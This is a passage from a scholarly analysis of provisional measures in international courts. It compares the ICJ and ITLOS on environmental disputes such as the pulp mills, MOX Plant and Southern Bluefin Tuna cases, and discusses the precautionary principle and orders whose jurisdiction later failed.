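Argentina asked the court to have Orion dismantled and reminded it of the risk that Uruguay had accepted in 2006. Under the general law of reparation, a state need not restore the earlier situation if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. The parties disagreed about when to measure that burden. Uruguay said at the time of judgment, when dismantling the mill would mean tearing down a working factory. Argentina said the latest possible date was the start of the case, because from then on Uruguay knew what it was risking.

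The value of the 2006 statement depends on when the court measures the burden of dismantling. If it does so at judgment, a state that builds at its own risk can lower that risk by building faster, because each dollar it spends makes an order to dismantle less likely. Argentina's date would remove that advantage. The court did not choose between the two dates. It held that dismantling was not an appropriate remedy for purely procedural breaches, since Uruguay had been free to build after the talks and had broken no duty to protect the river.

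Under the judgment, a builder therefore has little to fear from failing to consult. The judgment does not show what would have happened if the Orion mill had badly polluted the river.

### The wetland orders in Costa Rica v. Nicaragua

The ICJ was more willing to intervene in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over about three square kilometres of wetland at the mouth of the San Juan River. Both countries claimed the land, which Costa Rica had listed under the Ramsar Convention, a treaty that protects wetlands. In 2010 Nicaragua cleared a channel across it while dredging the river nearby. Nicaragua said it was reopening a natural waterway, but Costa Rica said Nicaragua was cutting a new canal through Costa Rican territory.

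The first order, issued by the International Court of Justice in *Certain Activities* (2011), restrained Nicaragua less than Costa Rica wanted. Nicaragua told the court that its work on the channel was "over and finished", so the court saw no need to prohibit digging, felling trees or dumping sediment. It also refused to suspend the dredging. Costa Rica relied on a report by the Ramsar secretariat that found serious damage to the wetland, while Nicaragua had its own environmental assessment and a supporting report by Dutch experts. The court concluded that the evidence did not show that the dredging posed a risk of irreparable prejudice, or that any such risk was imminent.

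The court did order both countries to keep all civilian, police and security personnel out of the disputed land, because both claimed the territory and people might be hurt or killed. By 13 votes to 4, it made an exception for Costa Rican environmental staff, who could enter only as far as necessary to prevent irreparable damage to the wetland, after consulting the Ramsar secretariat and notifying Nicaragua.

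Costa Rica returned to the court in September 2013 with satellite images of two new channels through the wetland. One led to a trench on the beach, close to the sea. If water broke through, the river could take a new course across the disputed land. According to a summary of the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2013), the court unanimously reaffirmed the 2011 measures on 22 November and added several more. It ordered Nicaragua to stop all dredging and other activity in the disputed territory, remove its people and fill the trench within two weeks.

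Three weeks later, the court refused Nicaragua's request about a road that Costa Rica was building along the river. Nicaragua feared that soil from the roadworks was washing into the water.

| Request | Harm alleged | Whose land | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2006 | Future pollution from two mills | Undisputed | Refused |
| Costa Rica, 2011: dredging | Lower river flow and damage to the wetland | Nicaragua's river | Refused |
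| Costa Rica, 2011: presence in the wetland | Loss of control over territory, violent incidents | Disputed | Both sides' personnel excluded |
| Costa Rica, 2013 | New channels that could divert the river | Disputed | Works stopped, trench filled |
| Nicaragua, 2013 | Sediment from a road | Undisputed | Refused |

The court refused every request that depended on a contested forecast of an activity's effects on a river. In November 2013, images showed that Nicaragua had dug the channels and that little beach separated the trench from the sea, so the court did not need such a forecast to establish those facts. The new work had also made it hard to rely on Nicaragua's assurance that the digging was over.

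The disputed title to the land mattered as much as the images. Because Costa Rica had a plausible claim to it, the digging itself threatened its rights, whatever the ecological effect. Argentina had no claim to the ground under the mills, so it had to show harm from their discharges. In its final judgment, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice awarded the right bank of the river as far as its mouth to Costa Rica, the party that the orders had protected.

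### Whether the ICJ and ITLOS really differ

ITLOS arguably requires less evidence than the ICJ. In the tuna and Johor Strait cases, it ordered measures without finding that the activity was likely to cause harm. The ICJ refused Argentina's request because Argentina had not provided evidence of irreparable pollution. Roy's note on the 2007 order, *I.C.J. maintains high evidentiary standard*, focuses on the court's demand for evidence.

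The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS and the ICJ also seem to disagree about consultation. In 2026 the Chamber treated a lost chance to take part in a decision as irreparable, whereas the ICJ thought in 2006 that it could repair a similar loss at the end of the case.

But the tribunals differ less in what they actually stopped. ITLOS refused to suspend the MOX plant and let Singapore's reclamation continue, and it based its tuna limits on quotas that all three countries had once accepted. The special chamber's ban on new drilling and the ICJ's order about the trench both prevented permanent physical changes to ground that two states claimed. Given these results, Argentina would probably not have won a suspension at ITLOS either.

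Some of the remaining difference comes from the treaties, because Article 41 lacks the separate environmental ground found in Article 290. The River Uruguay already had a joint commission that could regulate pollution, so an order to cooperate might have seemed less necessary than in the MOX Plant case.

That last explanation is not very convincing, because Argentina's complaint was that Uruguay had bypassed the commission, and the court later agreed. Article 41 allowed the court to order the two countries to use the commission, since consultation was one of the rights in dispute. In the MOX and Johor cases, ITLOS refused to stop the work but imposed similar duties as binding measures, while the ICJ only urged the parties to respect them. This is the clearest real difference between the two courts, and it affects what an applicant with weak scientific evidence can expect. Uruguay had already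 offered joint monitoring, so a binding order to begin it before Orion opened would have added very little to Uruguay's burden.

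## Prudence and caution compared with the precautionary principle

ITLOS did not adopt the precautionary principle in the tuna, MOX Plant or Johor Strait orders, although the applicants relied on it in all three cases. It instead wrote "prudence and caution" each time, without defining the phrase. The precautionary principle is therefore only one possible reason why ITLOS has acted on weaker evidence than the ICJ.

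### What the applicants asked for

Hayashi records that in August 1998 Australia and New Zealand sent Japan diplomatic notes accusing it of breaching "customary international law, including the precautionary principle". (Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as binding.) When they went to ITLOS in 1999, they asked it to order all three countries to "act consistently with the precautionary principle" when fishing for the tuna. According to *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* (1999), Japan denied that the principle was part of general international law, but said it was just as committed to sustainable fishing as the other two countries.

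Ireland relied on the precautionary principle for both the burden of proof and urgency. Malaysia argued more generally that precaution should guide how Singapore carried out its duties under UNCLOS. Singapore replied that the circumstances gave no reason to apply the principle to provisional measures, according to the French text of the Johor order (ITLOS, *Travaux de poldérisation à l'intérieur et à proximité du détroit de Johor*, 2003). ITLOS did not rule on either argument.

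ITLOS also used its phrase "prudence and caution" in two ways. In the tuna order, it said that the three countries "should in the circumstances act with prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock, which is advice about how to fish. In the MOX and Johor orders, it said that prudence and caution "require" the two neighbouring states in each case to exchange information about risks and effects. It did not explain in any of these passages how the judges themselves should treat uncertain evidence.

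### Three readings of the phrase

Some lawyers think ITLOS applied the precautionary principle under another name. *Precautionary Approach at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (Schiffman, 2005) calls the tuna cases "a rare judicial pronouncement on the application of the Precautionary Principle". Shearer, the judge appointed by Australia and New Zealand, wrote that the measures were "rightly based upon considerations deriving from a precautionary approach", even though the tribunal had not found it necessary to discuss the subject. Székely, Ireland's appointee in the MOX Plant case, said the same of the consultations ITLOS ordered there, although he thought the tribunal would have suspended the plant if it had applied the principle properly.

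Shearer was more guarded than Székely and doubted that the precautionary principle could by itself mandate action. He quoted the Chilean lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who had pointed out that scientific uncertainty is normal in fisheries. If uncertainty alone could stop an activity, nobody could fish. Shearer said this was why some people prefer to speak of a precautionary "approach".

Edward Laing and Tullio Treves thought that ITLOS had taken a weaker approach, suited to interim orders. *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing* concluded that ITLOS had adopted a precautionary approach for provisional measures "in such a case as the present". Laing preferred the word "approach" because it allows some flexibility and avoids premature statements about what the law should be. He did not think the judges could decide, on the arguments they had heard, whether the principle was customary law. Treaties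 described it in different terms, and no authoritative judicial decision clearly supported it. But he found precaution in UNCLOS itself, in its duties to conserve fish and in the power under Article 290 to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

Laing combined his view of precaution with a lenient view of provisional measures in general. He thought ITLOS had deliberately not required irreparable prejudice, and that the main question was whether a measure was appropriate. That part of his reading no longer holds, because since 2010 ITLOS has required a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice.

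Treves relied on precaution to find that the tuna case was urgent. He thought a collapse of the stock was uncertain and unlikely in the months before the arbitrators could act. But the stock had been deteriorating for years, and he reasoned that each further decline could count as serious harm because the declines added up towards a collapse. Scientists disagreed about whether the stock had recently begun to improve, and if it had, there might be no further decline to prevent. Because of this disagreement, Treves wrote that the urgency requirement was "satisfied only in the light of such precautionary approach". He regretted that ITLOS had applied prudence and caution only to the countries' future conduct and not, at least openly, to its own assessment of urgency.

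He did not think this required a rule of customary law. Provisional measures exist to keep the facts from changing before judgment, so in his view some precaution is inherent in them. He noted that the Italian, Spanish and Portuguese names for such measures contain the idea of caution, as in *misure cautelari*. This point about language proves little and is much weaker than his reasoning about the stock, because a judge who worries about wrongly stopping a lawful project is also being cautious.

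Rüdiger Wolfrum came closest to reading "prudence and caution" as ordinary judicial care. In the MOX Plant case, he observed that ITLOS had not mentioned the precautionary principle or approach in the tuna order and "only stated" that the parties should act with prudence and caution. He attributed the difference between the two cases to the agreed fact that the tuna stock was at its lowest recorded level. He saw "no room" for the principle in protecting Ireland from pollution at the interim stage. But he thought prudence and caution gave the two governments good reason to cooperate, so he did not treat the phrase as another name for the principle.

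*国際海洋法裁判所の暫定措置命令における予防概念の意義（２・完）*, a Hokkaido University law review article on precaution in ITLOS's interim orders, takes a position between Wolfrum's and Székely's. It concludes that ITLOS did not accept a rule requiring advance proof of harmlessness, but that there is some basis for thinking the tribunal used precaution as an abstract guideline when it interpreted the convention. It also notes that Ireland had told the judges that the precautionary principle directs courts, as well as policymakers, to exercise prudence and caution under uncertainty. Ireland was thus presenting "prudence and caution", the tribunal's own phrase from 1999, as a statement of the principle.

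The French texts offer a small test of these readings. The French version of the MOX order, ITLOS's *Usine MOX* (2001), is as authoritative as the English one and uses the phrase "la prudence et la précaution". Ireland's pleading appears a few paragraphs earlier as the "principe de précaution", so a French reader could easily connect the two. But the French text of the Johor order uses "la circonspection et la prudence", which omits *précaution*. If ITLOS had intended a quiet reference to the principle in 2001, it is odd that it dropped the reference two years later, when Malaysia had also pleaded the principle.

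The phrase "prudence and caution" may have been useful because it was vague. Wolfrum and Székely disagreed about almost everything to do with precaution in the MOX Plant case, but both voted for the order, and each could explain its wording in his own way. An express ruling on the precautionary principle would probably have divided the judges.

Treves best explains the tuna order, because without some form of precaution ITLOS could not have answered Japan's claim that the stock was recovering. Wolfrum's account is sufficient for the MOX order, where ITLOS could rely on the duty to cooperate without finding that the plant was dangerous.

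### Findings on the evidence in four cases

| Case | What the judges found about the evidence | Fact that helped the applicant | Main restraint or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Bluefin Tuna | They could not conclusively assess the science, but measures were urgent | All three countries agreed that the stock was severely depleted | Catch limits |
| MOX Plant | No urgency before the arbitrators were in place | The two governments had hardly cooperated | Consultation and monitoring |
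| Johor Strait (works at Tekong) | Harm to the marine environment could not be excluded | Singapore had not assessed the effects on Malaysian waters | Independent expert study |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire | Not enough evidence of imminent serious harm to the sea | Drilling would permanently change a seabed that both states claimed | No new drilling; strict monitoring |

These findings answer different questions, so ranking them from the lowest standard of proof to the highest would be misleading. The judges commented on the state of the science in the tuna case and on timing in the MOX Plant case. The Johor finding was about whether harm was possible, while the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire finding was about whether it was imminent. A tribunal could consistently find that harm from a project is possible and that nobody has shown it to be imminent.

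The phrase "prudence and caution" does not explain why the results differed, because ITLOS used it when it limited catches, when it ordered only consultation and when it ordered a study. It also used the phrase in the M/V Louisa case, where it prescribed no measures.

The facts of the cases explain the outcomes much better than the choice between "prudence and caution" and "the precautionary principle" does. In the tuna case, the parties agreed on the danger and had agreed on quotas in the past, while the MOX Plant case had no comparable agreement. In the Straits of Johor case, both governments had already accepted a joint study. ITLOS found that Malaysia's claim to territorial sea at Tuas was not in itself a sufficient basis for measures, but that the mere possibility of environmental harm at Tekong was enough to justify a study.

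But judges also decide which facts matter. In 2003 ITLOS held Singapore's lack of an assessment against it, whereas in 2001 it did not mention the weaknesses of the British environmental statement in its reasons on urgency. The orders differ partly because the United Kingdom had at least produced a statement and ITLOS was considering a shorter period in 2001. By 2003 ITLOS had also become more willing to treat missing information as a problem in itself.

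### Whether precaution reduced the proof of harm required

The tuna order suggests that precaution may let an applicant succeed with weaker evidence of harm, since ITLOS restricted Japan's catch without deciding whether the extra fishing would damage the stock. Treves's opinion also supports this view, because he accepted that the ordinary urgency requirement would not have been met without relying on precaution.

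In the MOX case, Treves thought the scientific evidence neglected the few months before arbitration and was not substantial enough even to raise the question of whether it was conclusive. Precaution can therefore help an applicant whose evidence about the relevant risk is uncertain, but not one who has hardly any evidence about that risk in the relevant period.

In the Straits of Johor case, ITLOS accepted very weak proof, but only to justify studying the land reclamation works and carrying them out with care. The special chamber's monitoring order against Ghana was similar. In these cases the judges seem to have required less proof for measures that placed a lighter burden on the respondent. ITLOS has not stated such a rule, and the Southern Bluefin Tuna order fits it only loosely, since the catch limits were a real burden on Japan. The tribunal was probably willing to impose them because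 the parties agreed that the stock was depleted.

Under such a rule, a tribunal might prescribe a measure because it imposes little burden, even when only a burdensome one could protect the applicant.

### Whether precaution shifted the burden of proof

A rule about the burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence settles nothing, and Ireland wanted that to be the United Kingdom.

Wolfrum wrote in 2001 that lawyers agreed on only one consequence of the precautionary principle, that it reversed the burden of proof. This probably overstated the agreement, since Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does not assign the burden of proof. In 1999, Laing had noted that ITLOS did not explicitly reverse the burden in the tuna case. He thought such questions should be left to the merits stage where possible, and warned that a reversal could be unfair and unrealistic for fishermen.

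Wolfrum argued that the principle, as he understood it, was unsuitable for interim orders. If a respondent had to disprove every alleged danger, an applicant would need only to argue "with some plausibility" that its rights or the sea were at risk. The respondent would have a few weeks to prove the opposite, which is rarely possible, so the order would become automatic. If the judges examined the respondent's evidence to avoid this, they would be starting to judge the merits. He added that a tribunal must consider the rights of both sides.

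His warning is a convincing objection to Ireland's argument, but a much less convincing one to Treves's use of precaution, which did not require Japan to prove anything. Australia and New Zealand still had to show that the stock was in danger, and they could do so because Japan agreed that it was severely depleted.

Reversing the burden of proof would also fail when both courses of action carry an environmental risk, as in the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire case. If each state could require the other to prove safety, the chamber could not use the precautionary principle to decide which risk to accept.

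No order in these cases reversed the burden of proof. The ICJ explicitly rejected the idea in its 2010 judgment on the Orion pulp mill. Argentina had argued that the 1975 river treaty took a precautionary approach, which required Uruguay to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. In paragraph 164, the court accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" in interpreting the treaty, but said it did not follow that the burden of proof was reversed. Uruguay had years to gather evidence before this ruling on the merits. A respondent has only weeks at the interim stage, so it would be strange to impose a heavier burden on it then.

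The court also said that a respondent should help by providing relevant evidence it holds. This milder rule fits how ITLOS treated Singapore's missing assessment in the Johor order, and it takes into account that an operator knows its own plant better.

### Whether precaution shaped the remedy

The influence of precaution on the orders is clearest in what ITLOS told the parties to do, since limiting catches, sharing information and commissioning a study are all reasonable responses to uncertainty.

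However, other considerations account for much of what ITLOS ordered. In the tuna case, applying the principle strictly might have led to a smaller total catch, but neither side had asked for that. Shearer considered whether ITLOS could have closed the whole fishery or halved the quotas if the evidence had alarmed it enough, and he concluded that it had no power to go so far beyond the parties' requests. Laing noted that ITLOS had also considered Japan's convenience. Japan had argued that breaking off the 1999 experiment would damage its scientific validity, and ITLOS let the round finish.

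Shearer would have preferred a firmer order against Japan alone, including a provisional finding that it had breached its obligations. He complained that ITLOS had acted "less as a court of law and more as an agency of diplomacy", a remark that Székely repeated in 2001. He thought the decisive fact was that Japan had fished above its last agreed quota without the others' consent. This could be established without a fisheries model, so his argument did not depend on precaution.

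Treves was unsure whether a precautionary approach was appropriate for protecting procedural rights, such as Ireland's right to information. He suggested it might be, because a state that consults its neighbours and shares information is also taking proper care to avoid harming them. This makes sense, but the duty to cooperate already required the consultations, so the measure in the MOX order would have a legal basis even without the phrase "prudence and caution". The tuna order would be much harder to explain without precaution, because ITLOS acted there on evidence that it could not assess.

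### What the advisory opinions added

In February 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS connected the tuna order with precaution in an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore or mine the international seabed. The seabed authority's regulations already required those states to apply a precautionary approach, so the chamber could treat it as binding. The chamber also said that precaution was part of the general obligation of due diligence, the duty to take appropriate care to prevent damage. A sponsoring state would breach that duty if it ignored "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence was insufficient.

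In paragraph 132, the chamber said this link between due diligence and precaution was implicit in the tuna order. It cited the order's passage on prudence and caution, its acknowledgement of scientific uncertainty and its finding that measures were urgent despite inconclusive evidence. Treves, who had regretted in 1999 that ITLOS did not explain itself, presided over the chamber. The chamber also described a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, without saying the process was complete.

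Paragraph 132 is the best authority for the view that "prudence and caution" always had precautionary content, and it weakens Wolfrum's narrower reading of the tuna order. But the paragraph concerns what a careful state must do. The chamber did not say that a tribunal may find urgency on less evidence, the use of precaution that Treves had defended in his own opinion.

ITLOS went further in its climate opinion of May 2024. A group of small island states had asked what UNCLOS requires of countries whose greenhouse gas emissions affect the sea. ITLOS said that states must apply the precautionary approach when they regulate this pollution and the science is uncertain. It acknowledged that UNCLOS does not mention the approach, but found it implicit in the convention's definition of pollution, which covers substances that are "likely to result" in harm as well as those that have already caused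 it. By contrast, Wolfrum had relied on the same definition in 2001, when he thought ITLOS could not classify the MOX plant's discharges as harmful without an assessment that belonged to the merits.

The two positions are compatible because a government regulating emissions has time to study them and can adjust its rules later, while a judge who must decide within weeks whether to stop a plant has neither advantage. The 2024 opinion therefore strengthens a state's duty to act on uncertain risks more than it strengthens a neighbour's claim to an immediate order.

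The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 similarly treated the "precautionary approach or principle" as a guide to interpreting other rules and as relevant to the care that states must take to prevent significant environmental harm. The court used both names and so avoided the choice that had seemed important to Laing and Shearer. The distinction matters less once precaution is part of due diligence, because a state can breach that duty whichever name a court uses.

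These opinions are not binding, but they could help an applicant at the first stages of a request. The applicant could argue that it has a right to its neighbour's due diligence and that the neighbour breached this duty by ignoring credible warnings. A tribunal could more easily find that claim plausible than a claim that the neighbour had already caused damage. The applicant would still have to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to its rights, or of serious harm to the marine environment, and the neighbour's carelessness would not prove that harm is imminent.

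The Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire order suggests that the difficulty is real. Four years after the 2011 opinion, the special chamber still found Côte d'Ivoire's evidence of imminent environmental harm insufficient, even though the case was about an activity with well-known pollution risks. The 2024 Zheng He order concerned a customs dispute and the 2026 seabed inquiry order concerned a company's procedural rights, so ITLOS had no occasion in either case to reconsider how much scientific proof it needs.

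## What happens to an order when jurisdiction fails

Interim orders are vulnerable to doubts about jurisdiction as well as science, because judges issue them before anyone has established that the tribunal has the power to decide the case. The judges bind the respondent after a first look at jurisdiction and a few days of argument. A full examination, months or years later, may show that the respondent never agreed to litigate the dispute.

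### The tuna award of August 2000

After ITLOS issued its order, a panel of five arbitrators chaired by Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the ICJ, took over the tuna dispute. The panel heard arguments on jurisdiction in Washington in May 2000, as Scoop reported. On 4 August it decided by four votes to one that it had no jurisdiction.

The arbitrators agreed with ITLOS on most points, including that the dispute was a legal one and that it did not arise only under the 1993 tuna convention. They reasoned that the same conduct can breach two treaties and that this was a single dispute under both. Japan also argued that the case was moot because it would now limit its experimental catch to 1,500 tonnes a year, a figure Australia had once been willing to accept. The arbitrators disagreed because Australia's offer was no longer open and the countries were also arguing about the design of the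 experiment.

Japan won on Article 281 of UNCLOS. When states have agreed on their own means of settlement, that article allows the convention's procedures to apply only if those means have failed and the agreement does not "exclude any further procedure". The arbitrators accepted that the talks had been long and serious and had failed, so the case depended on the second condition.

Article 16 of the 1993 convention requires members to consult and to choose a method such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. An unresolved dispute goes to the ICJ or to arbitration only if every party to it consents "in each case". If they can't agree to either, they must keep looking for a solution.

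Article 16 does not mention UNCLOS or expressly exclude any procedure. The majority thought this was "not decisive" because, in their view, the need for consent in each case showed that the three countries meant to keep these disputes out of any procedure that one of them could start alone. They added that the compulsory system in UNCLOS has large exceptions, and that clauses like Article 16, which appear in many later maritime treaties, would have little effect if UNCLOS overrode them.

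Kenneth Keith, a New Zealand judge, dissented. He read Article 16 as covering disputes about the 1993 convention but not disputes about UNCLOS, for which the three countries had already accepted compulsory procedures. Those procedures were central to the bargain behind UNCLOS, so he thought states had to use clear words to opt out of them.

Keith had the better argument. Requiring fresh consent for one procedure does not rule out a different procedure to which the parties have already consented. In 2015 the arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea agreed with him and required a clear statement of exclusion. ITLOS may therefore have been right about jurisdiction in 1999, even though the arbitrators in the earlier case made the final decision.

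### What remained after the revocation

The arbitrators, including Keith, unanimously revoked the ITLOS measures from the day they signed the award. The revocation was not retroactive, so Japan had been bound by the measures for the entire time they were in force, just over eleven months. This makes sense because Japan had accepted Article 290 by joining UNCLOS, and Article 290 requires only a preliminary finding of jurisdiction.

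The arbitrators also warned that revocation did not mean that the parties "may disregard the effects of that Order". They can't have meant this as a binding instruction, since they had just held that they had no power over the dispute. They justified it on practical grounds, saying that the order had halted Japan's programme for a time and changed how the three governments saw the dispute. The arbitrators noted that the gap over the size of the experimental catch had narrowed, and encouraged the governments to work with independent scientists on the experiment's design. They said a settlement would be more likely if nobody acted unilaterally in the meantime.

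The governments largely followed this advice. In 2001 the tuna commission adopted a joint research programme that included tagging fish and placing observers on boats. South Korea joined the commission that year and Taiwan's fishing fleet came under its rules in 2002, which solved part of the longstanding problem of catches by non-members. In October 2003 the members agreed on quotas again. The quotas for Japan, Australia and New Zealand were exactly the limits in the revoked order. Those limits were older than the order, so the order was not solely responsible for them, but Japan had now agreed to a cap that it had opposed in court.

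### The MOX Plant case and European law

In 2001 the United Kingdom told ITLOS that the European Court of Justice should hear much of Ireland's complaint. ITLOS rejected the objection after a preliminary review, but the objection became stronger in 2003. On 5 June, five days before their hearing was due to open, the arbitrators learned that the European Commission was considering legal proceedings over the case (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 3*, 2003).

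Both governments accepted that Article 282 would leave the arbitrators with no jurisdiction if only the European court could interpret UNCLOS in disputes between member states. Neither government argued that the court had this exclusive power, but the arbitrators could not be certain that the court would take the same view. They stopped the hearing after four days to avoid a ruling that conflicted with one from the court.

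The arbitrators' reasoning shows how low the test for prima facie jurisdiction is. They had "substantial doubts" about their jurisdiction, enough to refuse to hear argument on the merits. But they also held that none of the objections cast doubt on their prima facie jurisdiction, so they kept the ITLOS measure binding on both governments and considered Ireland's request for further measures.

The suspension could even have led to a stronger order. The arbitrators said that the longer wait for a final decision was a change of circumstances that would, if necessary, justify modifying the ITLOS measure. This is logical because a longer wait gives harm more time to occur, but it also means that doubt about a tribunal's jurisdiction can prolong or tighten the restraint on a state that may never have consented to the case.

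The European Commission sued Ireland in October 2003, and on 14 November the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 4* (2003) extended the suspension of the arbitration. The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland on 30 May 2006. The European Community had joined UNCLOS, so the court treated the pollution rules Ireland relied on as part of Community law. Member states had promised in the Community's founding treaty not to take disputes about that law to outside tribunals. The court also faulted Ireland for suing without first consulting the Community's institutions. It added that Ireland had not needed ITLOS to order interim measures, because the court could do so itself.

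The European court could decide only what European law required of Ireland, so its ruling did not annul the ITLOS order. Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007. The arbitrators ended the case in June 2008 with *Mox Plant Case (Ireland v United Kingdom), Procedural Order No. 6* (2008), without deciding whether they had jurisdiction.

For more than five years before Ireland withdrew, the United Kingdom had a binding duty to consult Ireland in a case that European law barred Ireland from bringing. Consultation was a light burden. If ITLOS had suspended the plant in 2001 "pending a decision" of the arbitrators, the operator could have waited years for a decision that never came, unless the arbitrators had agreed to lift the suspension. This is a good reason for the milder order, though none of the judges gave it.

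### When a court reverses its own first finding

The tuna and MOX cases passed from ITLOS to arbitrators. In two other cases, the court that made the first finding later reversed it.

In the M/V Louisa case, ITLOS found in December 2010 that a dispute about UNCLOS appeared to exist on a first look, without checking whether the articles Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had invoked fitted the facts. It checked them in May 2013 and found, by 19 votes to 2, that none fitted. According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in the M/V "Louisa" Case* (2013), Article 73 concerns the enforcement of fishing laws, which had nothing to do with Spain's criminal case. Article 87 protects the freedom of the high seas, which does not entitle a docked ship to leave port during a criminal case.

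Saint Vincent added a human rights claim only after the written pleadings had closed. ITLOS refused to let the new claim turn the case into a different dispute, but it remarked that states must respect human rights and due process.

ITLOS had ordered no measures in 2010, so there were none for the judgment to end. But Spain had spent two and a half years defending against a claim for at least $10 million that the tribunal had no jurisdiction to decide.

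The reversal had more effect at the ICJ. During its war with Russia in August 2008, Georgia sued under the international convention against racial discrimination, alleging that Russia was discriminating against ethnic Georgians in South Ossetia and Abkhazia. On 15 October the court voted 8 to 7 to order both states to refrain from racial discrimination, protect people and property, and allow humanitarian aid.

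The convention on racial discrimination lets a state go to the ICJ over a dispute "not settled by negotiation". When the court ordered provisional measures in 2008, the majority thought Georgia needed only to have tried to raise the matter with Russia, and that contacts between the governments and debates in the UN Security Council were enough. On 1 April 2011 the court ruled, by 10 votes to 6, that the convention required a genuine attempt to negotiate about racial discrimination itself. It found that the dispute had begun only on 9 August 2008, three days before Georgia sued, and that Georgia had made no such attempt in that time. The court therefore had no jurisdiction, and the order lapsed with the judgment.

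| Case | First look | Full look | What happened to the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Bluefin Tuna | Jurisdiction (ITLOS, 1999) | None, 4–1 (arbitrators, 2000) | Revoked after 11 months |
| MOX Plant | Jurisdiction (ITLOS, 2001; arbitrators, 2003) | Never completed | Remained in force while the case was suspended |
| M/V Louisa | Jurisdiction (ITLOS, 2010) | None, 19–2 (ITLOS, 2013) | ITLOS had ordered none |
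| Georgia v. Russia | Jurisdiction (ICJ, 2008) | None, 10–6 (ICJ, 2011) | Lapsed after 29 months |

Revoking an order requires a decision, which the tuna arbitrators could make under Article 290(5). An order can also lapse without a separate decision. Since its Anglo-Iranian Oil judgment of 1952, the ICJ has treated its interim orders as ending automatically when it finds that it has no jurisdiction. In practice, the respondent is free of the order either way. If a case is suspended, the proceedings stop but the order continues.

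What a state may do after an order ends depends on how much the order added to the state's existing obligations. The ICJ reminded Georgia and Russia in 2011 that they still had to obey the convention against racial discrimination, which already imposed most of what the 2008 order had required. Japan had never accepted that the old tuna quotas still bound it, so revoking the tuna order removed the only undisputed legal limit on its catch.

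### Who pays for a restraint that should not have happened

The tuna award did not compensate Japan for the fish it had not caught under the order. The order was in force in June and July 2000, when a second round of experimental fishing would probably have taken place. Australia estimated that the catch from such a round was worth tens of millions of dollars. Japan's loss was smaller, because fishing has costs and some of the fish would still be there to catch later, but Japan had no obvious way to recover any of that loss.

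Under the general law of state responsibility, a state owes compensation for a wrongful act, and asking a tribunal for protection in good faith is not wrongful. The tuna arbitrators expressly found that Australia and New Zealand had not abused the process. Legal costs are a separate matter, but applicants seldom have to pay the other side's. In the Louisa case, ITLOS left each side to pay its own. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, when the United Kingdom asked for its costs of defeating Ireland's 2003 request, the arbitrators put off the question until their final award.

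Other systems put more of the risk on the applicant. In German civil procedure, a party that obtains an injunction must pay for the resulting damage if the injunction proves to have been unjustified from the outset, even when the party was not at fault. The arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, have provided since 2010 that an applicant may be liable if the arbitrators later decide that they should not have granted the measure "in the circumstances then prevailing". Those words would protect an applicant whose case looked sound at the time, as Australia's and New Zealand's did.

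ITLOS could probably do something similar without a change to UNCLOS, since Article 290 lets it prescribe whatever is "appropriate under the circumstances". It has already required bonds in cases about detained ships. In 2013 it ordered Russia to release the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise once the Netherlands posted a €3.6 million bond, and in 2019 it set a $14 million bond for Switzerland over a tanker detained by Nigeria. Those bonds protected the detaining state's claims against the ship. A bank guarantee could also cover a respondent's losses from a halt, payable if the arbitrators later found that they had no jurisdiction. Setting the terms in advance would avoid asking a tribunal without jurisdiction to award damages.

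A poor state, however, might not be able to afford the guarantee. A small island country that asked ITLOS to stop pollution of the high seas would be risking its own money to protect everyone's interests. A tribunal could address this by capping the amount according to the applicant's means, and by requiring no guarantee when it orders only consultation or a study. But with a low cap, the respondent would still bear most of the loss.

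### Whether a stricter test would help

In his 2010 dissent in the Louisa case, Wolfrum argued that a tribunal should compare the articles an applicant invokes with the facts it already knows. He thought the judges should not leave this check to the merits stage, because an interim restraint depends on the respondent's consent. He examined each of Saint Vincent's articles and reached much the same conclusions as ITLOS did in 2013. The comparison needed only evidence available in 2010, and it would have spared both sides the rest of the case.

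The Louisa case was easy, however. The tuna case depended on what three governments had meant by a clause that did not mention UNCLOS, and lawyers still disagree about it. The MOX case depended on a question of European law that the European court did not answer until 2006. A stricter initial review of jurisdiction would not have produced a reliable answer to either question within a month. It would have encouraged respondents to raise complicated objections, and an applicant could have lost its protection because the law was difficult, even if the danger was urgent.

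Closer scrutiny of jurisdiction does not guarantee the right result either. Wolfrum cited the ICJ's 2008 order in Georgia v. Russia as an example of a court examining its jurisdiction carefully, but just over three months after he wrote, the ICJ decided that it had no jurisdiction in that case.

Wolfrum would apply his test less strictly when ITLOS acts under Article 290(5) on behalf of an arbitral tribunal that has not yet been formed, because that tribunal has the right to decide its own jurisdiction. This is awkward for respondents, who did not choose ITLOS as a forum. But a strict test could deny the applicant protection before the arbitrators could consider whether they have jurisdiction.

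Tribunals would do better to let doubts about jurisdiction affect how much they restrain the respondent. In the Leubsdorf-Posner formula, the applicant's chance of winning includes the chance that the tribunal has jurisdiction. If the chance of jurisdiction is 50%, and the applicant would have a 60% chance of winning on the merits, the applicant's overall chance is 30%. That might justify an order to share information but not one to close a factory. Judges could reason this way without stating such numbers.

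Tribunals can also limit the damage by deciding jurisdiction quickly and separately from the merits. The tuna arbitrators did so within a year of the ITLOS order, so Japan had missed at most one round of experimental fishing when they revoked it. The ICJ also heard Russia's objections before the merits, but ruled on them almost two and a half years after its order.

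## Whether states comply with provisional measures

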